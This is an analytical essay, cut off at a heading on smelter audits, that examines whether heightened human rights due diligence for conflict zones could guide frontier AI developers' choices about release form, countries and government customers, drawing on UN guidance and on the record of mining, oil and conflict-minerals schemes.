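# Heightened human rights due diligence as a model for frontier AI deployment decisions

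## What is human rights due diligence, and what does deploying an AI model involve?

Heightened human rights due diligence is the stricter form of checking that UN and OECD standards call for when a company's business is connected to a conflict-affected area, meaning a place with armed conflict, occupation, widespread violence or strong warning signs of them. (The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD, is a body of mostly wealthy states. Its guidelines for multinational companies use the term "enhanced" instead of "heightened".) *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (Miller, Cechvala and Kaye, 2025), a training guide for the UN Development Programme, defines it as a process for assessing and addressing a company's impacts "on human rights and on conflict". The company studies the conflict, works out how its products and presence affect the fighting and the people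 caught up in it, and acts on what it finds. If it cannot limit the harm, it leaves, taking care over the damage that leaving may do.

Most of the experience with this process comes from mining, oil and telecoms. Companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models, often called frontier AI developers, now face similar decisions about where to sell, to whom, and in what form. Judging whether the process could help them requires first understanding its ordinary version.

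### The UN Guiding Principles

Ordinary human rights due diligence comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), usually shortened to the UN Guiding Principles. There are 31 of them, each with a commentary, and they rest on three pillars:

- States have a duty to protect people from human rights abuse by others, companies included.
- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to people's rights and dealing with the harm they are involved in.
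- Victims need access to remedy, through courts or by other routes.

The difference between "duty" and "responsibility" is deliberate. *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011), the report that presented the principles to the UN Human Rights Council, describes an earlier UN draft that would have given companies, directly under international law, the same range of duties that states accept by treaty. Business groups and human rights advocates fought over the draft, few governments backed it, and the UN's human rights commission declined to act on it. In 2005 the commission asked for a fresh start under a Special Representative, the post Ruggie held. After six years and 47 international consultations, he secured the Council's endorsement by leaving binding duties on companies out of the text.

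The Principles create no new obligations in international law. Human rights treaties generally bind states, and whether a company is legally liable for an abuse depends largely on national law. The UN human rights office nevertheless insists that the responsibility is not optional. Its guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), describes a standard of conduct that applies over and above local law, whether or not a company has signed up to it. A company that falls short may lose permits, investors, staff or its reputation, and sometimes it will also have broken a domestic law, such as one on pollution or workplace safety. These consequences put real but uneven pressure on companies, and one with few competitors and eager customers may feel little of it.

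The Principles cover every company, whatever its size, sector or ownership, including AI companies. *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights*, a briefing from the UN Global Compact, the UN's corporate responsibility initiative, lists AI providers among those with a responsibility to address harm, along with the businesses that deploy and distribute the technology.

### Assess, act, track, communicate

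Human rights due diligence is how a company puts its responsibility to respect human rights into practice. It resembles the risk management that any large firm already does, but it concerns risks to other people rather than risks to the company, such as lawsuits or bad publicity. The two kinds of risk often occur together.

To **assess** its impacts, the company identifies the harm it might do or is already doing. It examines local human rights conditions, identifies who could be affected, lists the rights at stake and projects how its plans could damage them. The United Nations text describes the aim as understanding "specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". The company should consult the people who could be affected directly where it can, and otherwise turn to independent experts or local human rights defenders. It should do this before it enters a market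 or launches a product, again when conditions change, and periodically after that. The 2012 guide adds that a company should also do this when people begin to use an old product for purposes its maker never intended, a situation familiar to software companies.

**Acting on the findings** requires someone with authority and a budget. In large companies, the people who study human rights usually work separately from the people who sign contracts and ship products, so an accurate assessment can change nothing. Under the Principles, companies should therefore share the findings with the departments whose decisions create the risk.

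**Track.** The company checks whether its response worked, using suitable indicators and feedback from inside and outside, including from the people affected.

The company **communicates** by telling outsiders enough to judge whether its response was adequate. If the risk of severe harm is high, it should publish formal reports, although it may withhold information that would endanger people or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality.

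The cycle then starts again, because a single assessment goes stale as soon as the business or its surroundings change.

A company with thousands of suppliers or customers cannot investigate each of them, so the Principles allow it to focus on the areas where the risk is greatest, judging by the customer's circumstances or the nature of the product. It has to examine only the harm a partner may do in connection with the company's own operations, products or services, not the partner's whole human rights record. An AI developer with millions of users would rely heavily on both allowances. However, the Principles never let a benefit in one place cancel a harm in another, so the developer could not excuse a harm by citing the good its models do elsewhere. The 2012 guide says that human rights have no equivalent of the carbon offset.

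### Cause, contribute, directly linked

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. The 2012 guide illustrates three degrees.

A company *causes* a harm when its own activity directly produces it, as when a factory exposes its workers to hazardous conditions without safety equipment. The company should stop the harm, prevent it from happening again and help remedy it for the people affected.

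A company *contributes* when its conduct helps or pushes someone else to cause harm. The guide's example is an internet company that gives user data to a government, which uses it to trace and prosecute dissidents. The company should end its own contribution, use whatever influence it has over the government to reduce the remaining harm, and help provide a remedy.

A harm is *directly linked* to a company when a business partner causes it and it is connected to the company's product or service, but the company did not contribute to it. For example, some clinics use medical scanners to identify female foetuses, which facilitates their abortion in favour of boys. In such cases, the company should use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, but the Principles do not require it to provide a remedy.

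For a company that sells a general-purpose tool, the distinction between contributing to an abuse and being directly linked to it matters because it determines whether victims can look to the company for redress. The distinction is not sharp, since the Principles count omissions as well as actions among a company's activities. A developer that left out an obvious safeguard might therefore have contributed to a customer's abuse, where a more careful developer would only have been linked to it. The Principles do not specify how obvious the safeguard has to be.

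### Leverage and severity

Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. It may come from contract terms, how much of the other party's business the company represents, the reputational value of the relationship, or acting together with other companies or a government. A company should use any leverage it has. If it has none, it should try to gain some, for example by offering training or working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after a credible assessment of the harm that ending it would do.

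The United Nations guide of 2012 makes some allowance for "crucial" relationships, which provide something essential to the business that the company cannot reasonably get elsewhere. A company may take longer to decide whether to leave such a relationship, though the more severe the abuse, the sooner it must see improvement. If it stays, it has to show continuing efforts to reduce the harm and accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences. Read literally, the definition fits a sole supplier better than a large customer, so a developer could not easily invoke it merely because a government contract was lucrative.

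Leverage is easiest to build before a contract exists. A company considering a new partner with a record of abuse should first ask whether it could restrain that partner in dealings involving the company's products. If it could, it should write the means of doing so into the agreement. If it could not, or if the risk is too high, the guide advises it to stay out. The guide also warns that contractual promises mean less without reasonable evidence that the other side is willing and able to keep them. That warning is relevant to the terms of use on which AI developers rely.

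The severity of a harm depends on its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (whether those affected can be restored to something like their former position). A harm can count as severe on any one of these. A company that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe ones and those that delay would make irreversible.

Conventional risk assessment multiplies an outcome's severity by its likelihood, so a remote catastrophe may rank below a common nuisance. Under the 2012 guide, a low probability does not offset a high severity, though probability can still help to settle the order of work in some circumstances. Later materials seem less strict, and the UN Global Compact briefing advises companies to prioritise technology risks by "severity and likelihood". A developer worried about rare but disastrous misuse of a model would get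 noticeably different advice from the two documents. The 2012 guide, which is stricter, is the official interpretation of the Principles.

### Why higher risk demands a more thorough process

All companies have the same responsibility, but the effort needed to meet it varies. Under Principle 17, the complexity of due diligence depends on the company's size, the risk of severe harm, and the nature and context of its operations. The 2012 guide treats the risk of severe harm as the most important factor. It gives the example of a firm of fewer than ten people that trades minerals from an area where mining is linked to conflict and abuse. Despite its size, the firm needs policies and processes proportionate to a very high risk.

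Heightened due diligence follows from this rule. The UN's expert Working Group on business and human rights acknowledged in *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions* (2020) that the Principles do not mention a special type of due diligence for conflict. The Working Group reasoned that because higher risk calls for a more complex process, and conflict raises the risk of gross abuses, due diligence in conflict should be heightened accordingly. It added an analysis of the conflict itself and of the company's effect on it to the ordinary steps.

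If the level of due diligence should depend on risk, then an AI product that could do severe harm should get more thorough checks even in a peaceful country. This argument supports a demanding process, but it does not by itself show that the tools made for conflict zones are the right ones for AI.

### The law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law limits how parties fight wars and protects people who take no part in the fighting. It applies only in armed conflict, including military occupation, and does not cover riots or protests. Human rights law still applies during armed conflict, although states may suspend some rights in an emergency.

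Unlike the Guiding Principles, international humanitarian law is binding, and it can apply to company staff personally. *What private businesses need to know about international humanitarian law* (2024), a post from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and two national societies, says the law directly binds individuals whose activities are sufficiently connected to an armed conflict. The Working Group's 2020 report says direct military, logistical or financial support may be enough, even far from the battlefield and even if the company never meant to help either side. It adds that deciding which activities qualify can be complex. Staff who break the rules risk prosecution or civil claims, as do staff who are complicit in someone else's violation.

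*From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025) applies the same law to employees of technology companies. It also warns that a data centre or service can become a lawful target if a warring party uses it to make an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would give that party's enemy a definite military advantage. An attack would also harm civilian customers on the same machines, so the paper advises companies to separate military from civilian systems as far as feasible.

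### What a developer decides when it deploys a model

Deploying an AI model involves several choices, which the developer can reverse to different degrees.

| Choice | Main options | What the developer can undo later |
|---|---|---|
| Form of release | Hosted access, where the model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls; or open weights, where anyone may download the model's parameters and run it | Hosted access can end at any time; published weights are out for good |
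| Breadth of access | General release, or selected users only | Widening is easy; narrowing means cutting off people who already depend on the model |
| Countries | Which ones to serve, and how to treat foreign-owned firms | The developer can close a market, though some users will find a way round |
| Government customers | Which governments and agencies, for which tasks | Depends on the contract and on how deeply the agency has built the model into its work |
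| Usage policy | Which uses the terms forbid, and for whom | The developer can rewrite the terms, but enforcement needs some view of what users do |

The form of release constrains most other deployment decisions. With hosted access, a developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, so it keeps what the Guiding Principles call leverage. Open weights have large benefits, because independent researchers can study the model and more people gain control over the technology. But users can switch off any external safety filter and, with some further training, remove the safeguards built into the model. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, notes that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and to trace. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to do most of its due diligence before release,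 because afterwards it has little leverage and can track little of what users do.

Developers already choose where to offer their models, and sometimes enforce strict limits. An archived version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* allowed access only in line with the company's use policy and list of supported regions. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* also barred any firm more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever the firm operates. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that some groups had been gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and that OpenAI's products were unavailable in China.

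These rules show that a developer can refuse whole classes of customer. Anthropic's stated reasons included the fear that such firms would use its models to advance their own AI and compete with American and allied companies, and a commitment to "democratic interests". These reasons concern who controls the customer. Human rights due diligence would start with the people whom the customer's use of the model might hurt, and could well lead a developer to refuse some friendly governments and accept some firms in rival states.

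Many developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to the dangerous capabilities a model reaches. A capability threshold does not determine whether a particular ministry in a particular war should have the model. Due diligence in conflict zones was designed for such questions, but for companies that operate a mine or a mobile network, where the affected people live nearby and the company can, at least in principle, talk to them. Can this process constrain a company whose product reaches most of the world on the day of its release? Could anyone enforce it if the company did not want to follow it?

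## How is heightened due diligence carried out in a conflict zone?

Most of the procedure comes from three documents, none of them binding. The United Nations Working Group's report of 2020 supplied the reasoning. In 2022 the Working Group and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) followed it with a guide for companies, *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence for Business in Conflict-Affected Contexts*. The training guide that Miller and colleagues wrote for UNDP in November 2025 turns this material into eight steps:

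1. Understand the conflict.
2. Identify the company's effects on the conflict and on human rights.
3. Decide which effects to deal with first.
4. Work out how to deal with them.
5. Check those plans with the people they concern, and against the conflict analysis.
6. Build the plans into the company's policies, contracts and management.
7. Tell outsiders what the company is doing, where that is safe.
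8. Start again.

Ordinary due diligence has no equivalent of the first step, and it covers only the human rights half of the second.

### Deciding where it applies

A company first has to decide whether it is dealing with a conflict-affected area. The Working Group drew on a UN framework for preventing atrocities to identify four groups of triggers.

Armed conflict is the obvious sign that heightened due diligence is needed. The Working Group also includes other serious instability, such as irregular changes of regime, war in a neighbouring country, mass unemployment and deep inequality between groups, because genocide and crimes against humanity can happen in peacetime. Another sign is weak or absent state structures, indicated by courts that lack independence, security forces that civilians do not control, and widespread corruption. The Working Group believes many companies operate in such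 places with "wilful blindness", as if the state would protect people the way a well-governed one does. A record of serious violations also counts, particularly where nobody has prosecuted the perpetrators, compensated the victims or reformed the army and the courts.

The remaining triggers are warning signs. Large-scale violence needs weapons and organisation, which take time to assemble, so the preparations are often visible. The Working Group lists the stockpiling of arms, emergency laws, the suspension of important state institutions, hate speech against particular groups, signs of militias, bans on communication channels, and the expulsion of journalists or aid organisations. Acting on these signs early helps because a company will struggle to win trust once violence has broken out. Miller and colleagues write that companies which build local relationships beforehand are consistently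 better placed when violence starts.

The Working Group applies the same standard to reconstruction after the fighting ends. Governments then want investment almost regardless of the consequences, and a company's new business partner may recently have been a combatant.

To help companies apply the triggers, Miller and colleagues provide 18 yes-or-no questions. A single yes suggests that the place qualifies, and the company should then carry out the heightened process unless its activities there are very limited. Their rule for doubtful cases is "If in doubt, carry it out." This threshold is very low, because the questions include whether there is evidence of past or present violations of human rights law and whether inflammatory rhetoric is increasing. Nearly every country would get at least one yes, so a company that sells worldwide would end up applying the heightened process almost everywhere.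 It would need another way to decide where to focus its effort.

### Studying the conflict

A conflict analysis has three parts. The company identifies the root causes of the tension and the events that could trigger violence. It maps the people and groups involved, their motives, and their capacity and opportunity to do harm. It then assesses how its own operations, products or services affect the tensions. *Companies operating in conflict affected environments without impacting the conflict* (2024) quotes the 2022 guide's drafters, who describe the aim as identifying "flash points, potential triggers or the forces that are driving the conflict".

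Miller and colleagues work through an example based on a real oil project in sub-Saharan Africa, with the names changed. Two neighbouring peoples, the Swati and the Achur, raid each other's livestock and compete for water and pasture along a county boundary. Government commissions have drawn the boundary in three different places, and nobody has enforced any of the three versions. Local media blame the clashes on old grievances, which gives the government an excuse to do nothing.

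The company found oil on the Swati side and planned to pipe water to its wells from a reservoir on the Achur side. A reviewer who didn't know the history of the conflict could miss the risk in this plan. By Swati accounts, Achur groups violently drove the Swati population out of the reservoir area some 25 years ago, after a dam was announced, in order to control the jobs and the water. The pipeline would draw the company into that grievance. The company had also negotiated land deals privately with clan elders, in an area with no market price for land and no agreement about who was entitled to payment. These deals had already led clans to fight one another over their claims.

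When mapping the people involved in a conflict, companies should include both the armed parties and what the Working Group calls "mobilizers", people who can turn a grievance towards either violence or a peaceful settlement. Companies should take particular care with human rights defenders, who may make the same demands as a rebel group but pursue them peacefully. A company that mistakes an activist for a rebel and reports them to the authorities may put that person in serious danger.

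The evidence comes mostly from interviews and group discussions, because reliable data are scarce in war zones. Some interviewees will have an interest in misleading the company, and others will be afraid to say what they think. Miller and colleagues recommend comparing accounts from different sides and weighing each one against the speaker's interests. The analysis should also include false rumours that many people believe, because what people believe about each other drives the conflict whether or not it is true.

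### Why business is never neutral

A company can affect a conflict even if it takes no side. Managers often assume otherwise, which the United Nations Working Group calls one of the biggest misconceptions about operating in a conflict. It gives three examples. A company hires security guards because the area is dangerous, and their presence may escalate the violence even if they behave perfectly. A company recruits staff by fair procedures, but one group concludes that its rival is getting the jobs. A company buys land in an ordinary transaction, but the land is available only because someone drove out the people who lived there.

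In each case, a standard human rights review could find nothing wrong with the company's own conduct. This is the main argument for a separate conflict analysis, and a good one. The general claim that companies are "never neutral" is weaker than the examples. It is close to a truism, because almost any large employer changes a poor region somehow. The important question is whether the effect is large enough to act on.

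Miller and colleagues describe an oil company in another African country that had signed more than 400 separate agreements with local communities, many of them to fund development projects. No community knew what the others were getting, so each compared its own deal with rumours about theirs. The company also offered jobs and scholarships, and confusion over who received them inflamed tensions further. When ethnic fighting broke out in 2003, communities attacked the hospitals, clinics and schools the company had built, and damage to its infrastructure exceeded $1 billion. The region already had an armed militant movement and decades of grievance against the government, so the case study cannot show how much of the violence would have happened anyway.

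The Working Group makes no exception for technology companies. It sees no fundamental difference in outcome between a mining firm whose trucks are used by a known militia to attack a community and a social platform that lets known extremists post calls for the same attack. That seems right about outcomes, but a platform has far more posts to monitor than a mining firm has trucks.

### Deciding what comes first

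Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot address every problem at once begins with the most severe. For conflict zones, the United Nations Working Group added the question of how likely an issue is to start or worsen a conflict, and it recommended a fixed order. The examples here come from Miller and colleagues:

1. Issues that matter for both human rights and the conflict, such as security forces using violence to clear people off land.
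2. Issues that matter for the conflict but do not stand out as human rights problems, such as a development project that benefits one community and not its rival.
3. Human rights issues that are unlikely to cause or worsen conflict, such as a supplier's abuse of its workers.

The reasoning is that conflict usually does more severe harm to more people. For example, an employee's religion is rarely a company's most pressing human rights issue, but it may become one of the first to deal with where religious divisions drive the fighting.

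The Working Group's order differs from a ranking by severity alone because it ranks types of problem rather than individual harms, and the type is only a rough guide to how bad a harm is. For example, if a supplier held workers in debt bondage but had no connection to the fighting, that abuse would rank near the top by severity, but the Working Group's order would place it below a quarrel between two villages over a new clinic.

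UNDP has since abandoned the fixed order. In April 2026 it issued a revised training guide to correct the passages on priorities. Miller and colleagues now write that priority depends on severity, and that the three categories are "not a fixed mitigation queue". The conflict still counts as part of severity. A small harm that could set off fighting is more severe than it looks, because the fighting would affect many people and be hard to reverse. A severe and irreversible abuse with no link to the conflict can therefore take priority over a mild local tension.

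The corrected rule is better because it keeps the Working Group's insight without letting a problem's category override the harm it could cause. It is also harder to check. An outsider can often tell whether a problem is connected to the conflict, but how much a local tension might grow is a forecast, which a company could overstate or understate.

### From analysis to action

The company can carry out some responses itself, such as changing how it recruits, while others depend on outsiders, such as supporting mediated talks or using its leverage over a partner. Miller and colleagues recommend writing these responses into contracts, supplier codes, staff training and bonus schemes so that they last. Ultimate responsibility should lie with the chief executives and the board, and they advise against creating new internal structures where existing ones will do.

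Before acting, the company asks the people its plan would affect whether they foresee problems. It also checks the plan against the conflict analysis, in case addressing one harm would cause another.

A hydroelectric project in Latin America shows why consultation matters. The site lay in a canyon that guerrillas controlled, and both the company and the local community association accepted that construction would require soldiers. But the army had long regarded the residents as guerrilla collaborators, and the residents feared that soldiers would abuse them. Securing the site could therefore have endangered the people living nearby. According to Miller and colleagues, these fears delayed the agreement and led the company to look for a way to protect residents and hear their complaints. The resulting arrangement combined a dialogue forum, which the general in command had proposed, with a human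 rights observatory, which the community wanted.

The Working Group cites two similar cases from Colombia, in which companies spent two years on community development before starting technical work in insurgent territory. Residents then helped them resolve problems, including some that armed groups had caused. These cases are encouraging, but the Working Group offers them as evidence that engagement benefits business. Both companies finished their projects, but that doesn't show whether local people ended up safer.

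Companies should also provide a channel for complaints. In a war it may be the only one left, because the courts have stopped working and local organisations face repression. Fear keeps people from using it, so the Working Group calls for full confidentiality and protection for those who complain. The Working Group also warns that an internal channel may be the wrong place for allegations of killing or torture, and points to a practice in Colombia in which companies report abuses by soldiers or armed groups to the competent authorities and tell victims how to contact the Red Cross.

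Harm is harder to remedy in a conflict zone than in peacetime. A company can pay compensation for a field, but if its payments turned two communities against each other, more money may not reconcile them. Miller and colleagues suggest that mediation between them may sometimes be needed too.

### Dealing with armed groups

Many companies in conflict zones cannot avoid armed groups, which may control the road to a site or own a supplier. Dealing with them can be a crime. When the Working Group wrote in 2020, a company faced charges in France of financing terrorism for allegedly paying the Islamic State group for access to its own factory in Syria.

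The Working Group found that companies mostly leave contact with armed groups to field staff, who improvise, or even to local communities as go-betweens. It recommends that a company study each group's aims, structure and local support, and settle on a strategy before anyone makes contact. The company cannot be neutral, because it cannot avoid affecting the conflict, but it should stay impartial by refusing to support either side or excuse either side's abuses. Companies could also save money by sharing their analysis of armed groups, though most consider this unwise because of the legal risk.

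The advice conflicts on contact with armed groups where the law forbids it. The Working Group observes that companies have an interest in keeping governments informed of their dealings with armed groups, even where such contact is officially banned. This assumes that some companies will break the ban. Miller and colleagues recommend engaging armed groups only where it is safe and legal. Their advice is safer for a company's staff, but it offers little to a firm that an armed group has already approached. The Working Group acknowledges that its suggestions rest on personal experience and anecdote, because even humanitarian organisations have rarely discussed the subject openly.

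### Disclosure and monitoring

Companies should tell the people affected, and investors, how they are handling human rights and conflict risks. The parties to the conflict will also read whatever a company publishes, and Miller and colleagues warn that a detailed account could provoke them or expose the people who spoke to the company. This advice is sensible, but it means that the public may learn least about the company's reasoning in the most dangerous places, and that a company with something to hide can claim to be protecting its sources.

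As in ordinary due diligence, the company tracks its results and keeps the analysis up to date. Updating takes less work than the first analysis because the company already has most of the knowledge and contacts it needs.

### Suspension and responsible exit

The Guiding Principles cover ending a relationship with a business partner that abuses human rights, but they do not directly address a company's withdrawal from a war zone. The United Nations Working Group filled this gap with a general rule from the UN's 2012 guide: a company should always take into account the risks its decisions create for other people. A company that leaves therefore has to do more than evacuate its foreign staff.

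The need to leave seldom arises overnight, the Working Group reasons, so a company can plan for it. It should assess with its partners and the surrounding communities what its departure would do to them, and then reduce the damage. That may mean:

- giving workers, suppliers and communities reasonable notice
- continuing to pay staff for the length of the crisis, if the company is only suspending its work
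- training people who will lose their jobs
- protecting staff whom it cannot evacuate
- handing any social programmes to a suitable organisation, so that they do not simply stop.

Miller and colleagues, drawing on the 2022 guide, say the planning should start even earlier, ideally when the company plans its entry. They also cover the sale of a business, which the Working Group's passage on exit does not mention. They say the seller should assess whether the buyer is able to respect human rights and ask it to adopt specific policies. Their practice case is the telecoms company Telenor's departure from Myanmar. This addition on sales is important because a sale can look like a responsible exit while the same assets continue to do harm under a worse owner. But a request is weak, and the seller loses most of its leverage when the sale closes.

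The guidance is much more precise about how to leave than about when. Miller and colleagues tell companies to consider whether leaving could worsen the conflict and whether the harm to people would outweigh the benefits, but they do not specify whose benefits. *Business and human rights in challenging contexts*, a 2023 note from the UN human rights office, partly fills this gap. It says that a company that leaves under public pressure may improve its reputation without improving anything for people on the ground, so a gain in reputation should carry no weight in the decision.

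That still leaves companies a great deal of discretion. A company that wants to stay can nearly always show that leaving would hurt somebody, and one that wants to leave can point to the abuses around it. Neither the Working Group nor Miller and colleagues set a level of abuse at which staying becomes unacceptable.

Some businesses, which the Working Group calls "captive", cannot realistically leave. Most are local firms whose owners would become refugees if they closed, and a few depend on a mineral that is hard to find elsewhere. These firms face more pressure from armed parties than multinationals do. The Working Group asks for clearer law on when they could plead necessity.

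### A version for technology companies

Guards, land purchases and roads are problems for companies with physical sites. *Conflict-Sensitive Human Rights Due Diligence for ICT Companies* (Easterday, 2022) sets out a nine-step version of the process for information and communications technology companies. BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, and JustPeace Labs, which works on technology in conflicts, published the toolkit. Google and Meta funded it, so it may reflect what large technology firms consider feasible.

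The Working Group's triggers for heightened due diligence are all based on the state of a country. Easterday's most useful addition is that the process should also start when a company enters a market, releases a product or feature, changes a policy such as its content rules, or opens an office. Before a release, the company asks whether a government, militia or other party to a conflict is likely to use or misuse the product in ways that heighten the conflict. Before opening an office, it asks whether the government could then force it to obey abusive orders or give up control of its operations.

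Easterday also suggests how to divide effort among the many countries that qualify. The company keeps a list of them, sorts them into tiers by risk, and reviews the tiers every quarter, or at least monthly where the situation is changing quickly. Signs of atrocities weigh heavily. Market share matters less than in an ordinary business decision, because people may use a free product in a country where the company sees no market and so has hired nobody to deal with abuse. The company should consider harm to whole populations as well as to its users.

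The effort then rises with the intensity of the conflict:

| State of the conflict | Analysis | Coordination across teams |
|---|---|---|
| Static, low intensity | In-depth human rights assessment of a country or product | Occasional meetings |
| Fragile state, getting worse | Conflict assessment and rapid human rights assessment | Monthly meetings |
| Volatile, high intensity | Rapid assessment, revised as the conflict develops | Crisis team that meets daily |

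A full human rights assessment takes too long once a crisis has begun. Easterday therefore recommends studying in advance how each product tends to influence conflicts, and preparing responses that staff can adapt to a particular place.

The toolkit is also more concrete about who does the work, which helps the findings reach the people who can act on them. Product teams tell human rights staff when a new feature will reach a listed country. Sales teams answer questions about risky uses, and human rights staff warn product teams when a global change could have a particular effect in one conflict. Training differs by role, since a moderator handling complaints about deleted posts needs different help from an executive considering a new market. Teams also rehearse crises together so they can decide in advance what resources they would need.

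### Judgements that outsiders cannot check

Much of the process ends in a judgement that nobody outside the company can verify. The company weights the factors that put a country in a high or low tier, and Easterday suggests choosing the weights in internal workshops on how much risk the company will accept. The conflict analysis depends on interviews that the company often cannot publish. The company is also partly guessing when it estimates how severe a problem is, how much leverage it still has and what would happen if it left. Two competent analysts could interview the same people and rank the same problems differently.

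Easterday concedes that the analysis will contain "some subjectivity and uncertainty", and describes the distinction between causing, contributing to and being linked to a harm as inexact. She applies the UN human rights office's standard that a company should take all reasonable steps and rely on "available facts, intelligent foresight, and sound judgment".

The main safeguards are wide consultation, comparison of sources and outside expertise. Miller and colleagues advise companies with complex operations to consider bringing in specialists, and want senior people from every department to take part in the analysis. These measures should improve the judgement of a company that wants to get the answer right, but they do less to restrain one that has already decided, because the company chooses the specialists, selects many of the interviewees and controls what it publishes.

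Outsiders can still check some things. Emergency laws and communications bans are public, so anyone can ask when a company noticed them and what it did next. Local people know whether anyone consulted them, whether the complaints channel works and how much notice they had before the company left. Outsiders cannot tell whether the analysis influenced the decision or an executive commissioned it afterwards to justify a contract the company had already signed.

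## Has it reduced harm in mining and oil?

Mining and oil companies have used parts of this process for about 25 years, long enough for researchers to measure some of the results. One of the two main schemes, the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, covers the soldiers and guards who protect a site. The other, conflict minerals rules, covers metals from places such as the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups get part of their income from mines.

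The minerals rules changed what buyers did, and armed groups lost control of some mines. But most statistical studies have found that violence in eastern Congo did not fall, and several have found that it rose around gold mines. Members of the Voluntary Principles publish too little for outsiders to judge whether soldiers and guards now do less harm.

### Guards and soldiers

The Voluntary Principles came out of talks in 2000 between oil and mining companies, NGOs and governments, including those of the United States and Britain. All three groups belong to the body that runs the principles. It has more than 75 members and observers, according to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Activities Report 2025/26* (2026).

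A member company begins with a risk assessment. The Principles, reproduced in the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Governance Rules* (2024), list six things to examine: threats to staff and property, the potential for violence, the human rights records of local forces, whether the courts can hold abusers to account, the causes of local conflicts, and the risk that someone will misuse equipment the company hands over. Examining the causes of local conflicts is an early version of the conflict analysis that the UN later made central to heightened due diligence.

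The company's next step depends on who provides its armed security. If it hires private guards, it can set their terms. It should check the security firm's past use of force, exclude anyone credibly implicated in abuse, limit the guards to defensive work, and write these conditions into a contract it can end if the guards break them.

Soldiers and police answer to the government, so the company can mostly just make requests. It should tell commanders what conduct it expects, press them to keep known abusers away from the site, and urge them to use force only when strictly necessary. It should also report credible allegations of abuse to the host government and follow the investigation. The obvious weakness is that the government's own soldiers may have committed the abuse.

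The Principles create no legal obligations, and members oversee one another. Each company sends the secretariat an annual report, which goes onto a password-protected website. The company may also publish a version, which can differ from the one members see. A public summary describes the main issues without naming anyone, and every participant approves it before publication. Members also have to give a "verification presentation" on their operations and difficulties.

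A member that neglects its basic duties, such as reporting, usually has between six months and two years to correct the problem. If it fails to, it can lose its vote, and after two more years it may face expulsion. If members cannot agree on an expulsion, at least 75% of those present in each of the three groups must vote for it, so just over a quarter of the companies at the meeting could block another company's expulsion. An expelled company may reapply after a year.

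One argument for this secrecy is that a company may admit a problem in a closed meeting that it would never put in a public report. But the secrecy also leaves a public record that mostly lists activities. The 2025/26 report describes conferences, new members, and a course for 21 river guards in Ghana, but gives no figures on whether abuses at members' sites rose or fell. One of its more informative passages describes a study of Brazil in which consultants found that companies applied the Principles unevenly.

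### TotalEnergies in Mozambique

The French company TotalEnergies leads a large gas project in Cabo Delgado, a northern province of Mozambique where an Islamist insurgency began in 2017. In 2020 the company agreed with the government that a joint task force of soldiers and police would protect the site. The project gave the force practical support and paid its members bonuses, on condition that they respected human rights in line with the Voluntary Principles. In March 2021 insurgents attacked the nearby town of Palma, and TotalEnergies withdrew its staff and suspended the project.

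TotalEnergies later asked Jean-Christophe Rufin, a French doctor and former ambassador, to review the human rights situation. His 2023 report advised the company to end the direct link with the task force, because paying soldiers who were fighting insurgents could make the project a party to the conflict. The company had foreseen that soldiers might abuse people and had made their pay conditional, but the deeper problem was paying them at all. A conflict analysis should have identified that problem before the agreement was signed.

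In 2024 Politico reported that soldiers based at the site had held villagers in shipping containers in mid-2021 and killed many of them. TotalEnergies said it had no knowledge of such events. If the report is right, the safeguards failed when they were most needed, because the company had evacuated its staff and had few people left to notice what the soldiers were doing at its gate.

Mozambique's government joined the Voluntary Principles Initiative in May 2024 as an "engaged" member, the stage before full membership. During a delegation's visit in December 2025, more than four years after the attack on Palma, the government reaffirmed that it would write the national action plan that membership requires.

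### Conflict minerals rules

Eastern Congo produces gold and the "3T" minerals: tin, used in solder; tantalum, used in phone and computer components; and tungsten, used in cutting tools. Much of the mining is artisanal, meaning people dig by hand with little machinery. Around 120 armed groups operated in the region in 2020, and many of them tax miners or charge for access to the pits. Campaigners argued that if Western manufacturers stopped buying such minerals, the armed groups would run short of money.

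The OECD published guidance for buyers in 2011, with five steps:

1. Set up a policy, responsible staff and a system for tracing minerals.
2. Identify and assess the risks in the supply chain.
3. Respond to those risks, by pressing suppliers to change or by leaving them.
4. Have independent auditors check the due diligence at certain points in the chain.
5. Report publicly every year.

Under the guidance, buyers should immediately stop trading with suppliers linked to armed groups, but they can keep trading while they work on lesser problems such as bribery. Two laws then made parts of this approach compulsory.

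| | Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | EU Regulation 2017/821 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Manufacturers that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and whose products need these minerals | Importers of the minerals and metals above set volumes |
| Places covered | Congo and its nine neighbours | Any conflict-affected or high-risk area |
| Main duty | Find out where the minerals came from and report it | Carry out due diligence, including audits |
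| In force | First reports due in 2014 | January 2021 |

Section 1502 requires disclosure but has never banned Congolese minerals. A company first asks its suppliers which country its minerals came from. If the answer gives it reason to think they came from the region and not from scrap, it must trace their source and find out whether they benefited armed groups. It then files a report that investors and campaigners can read. The law relied on public embarrassment, and an American appeals court weakened that pressure by ruling that the government could not force companies to declare that their products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free". Since 2014, under SEC staff guidance, a company has needed an independent audit only if it chooses to call its products conflict free.

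### Why the audits happen at the smelter

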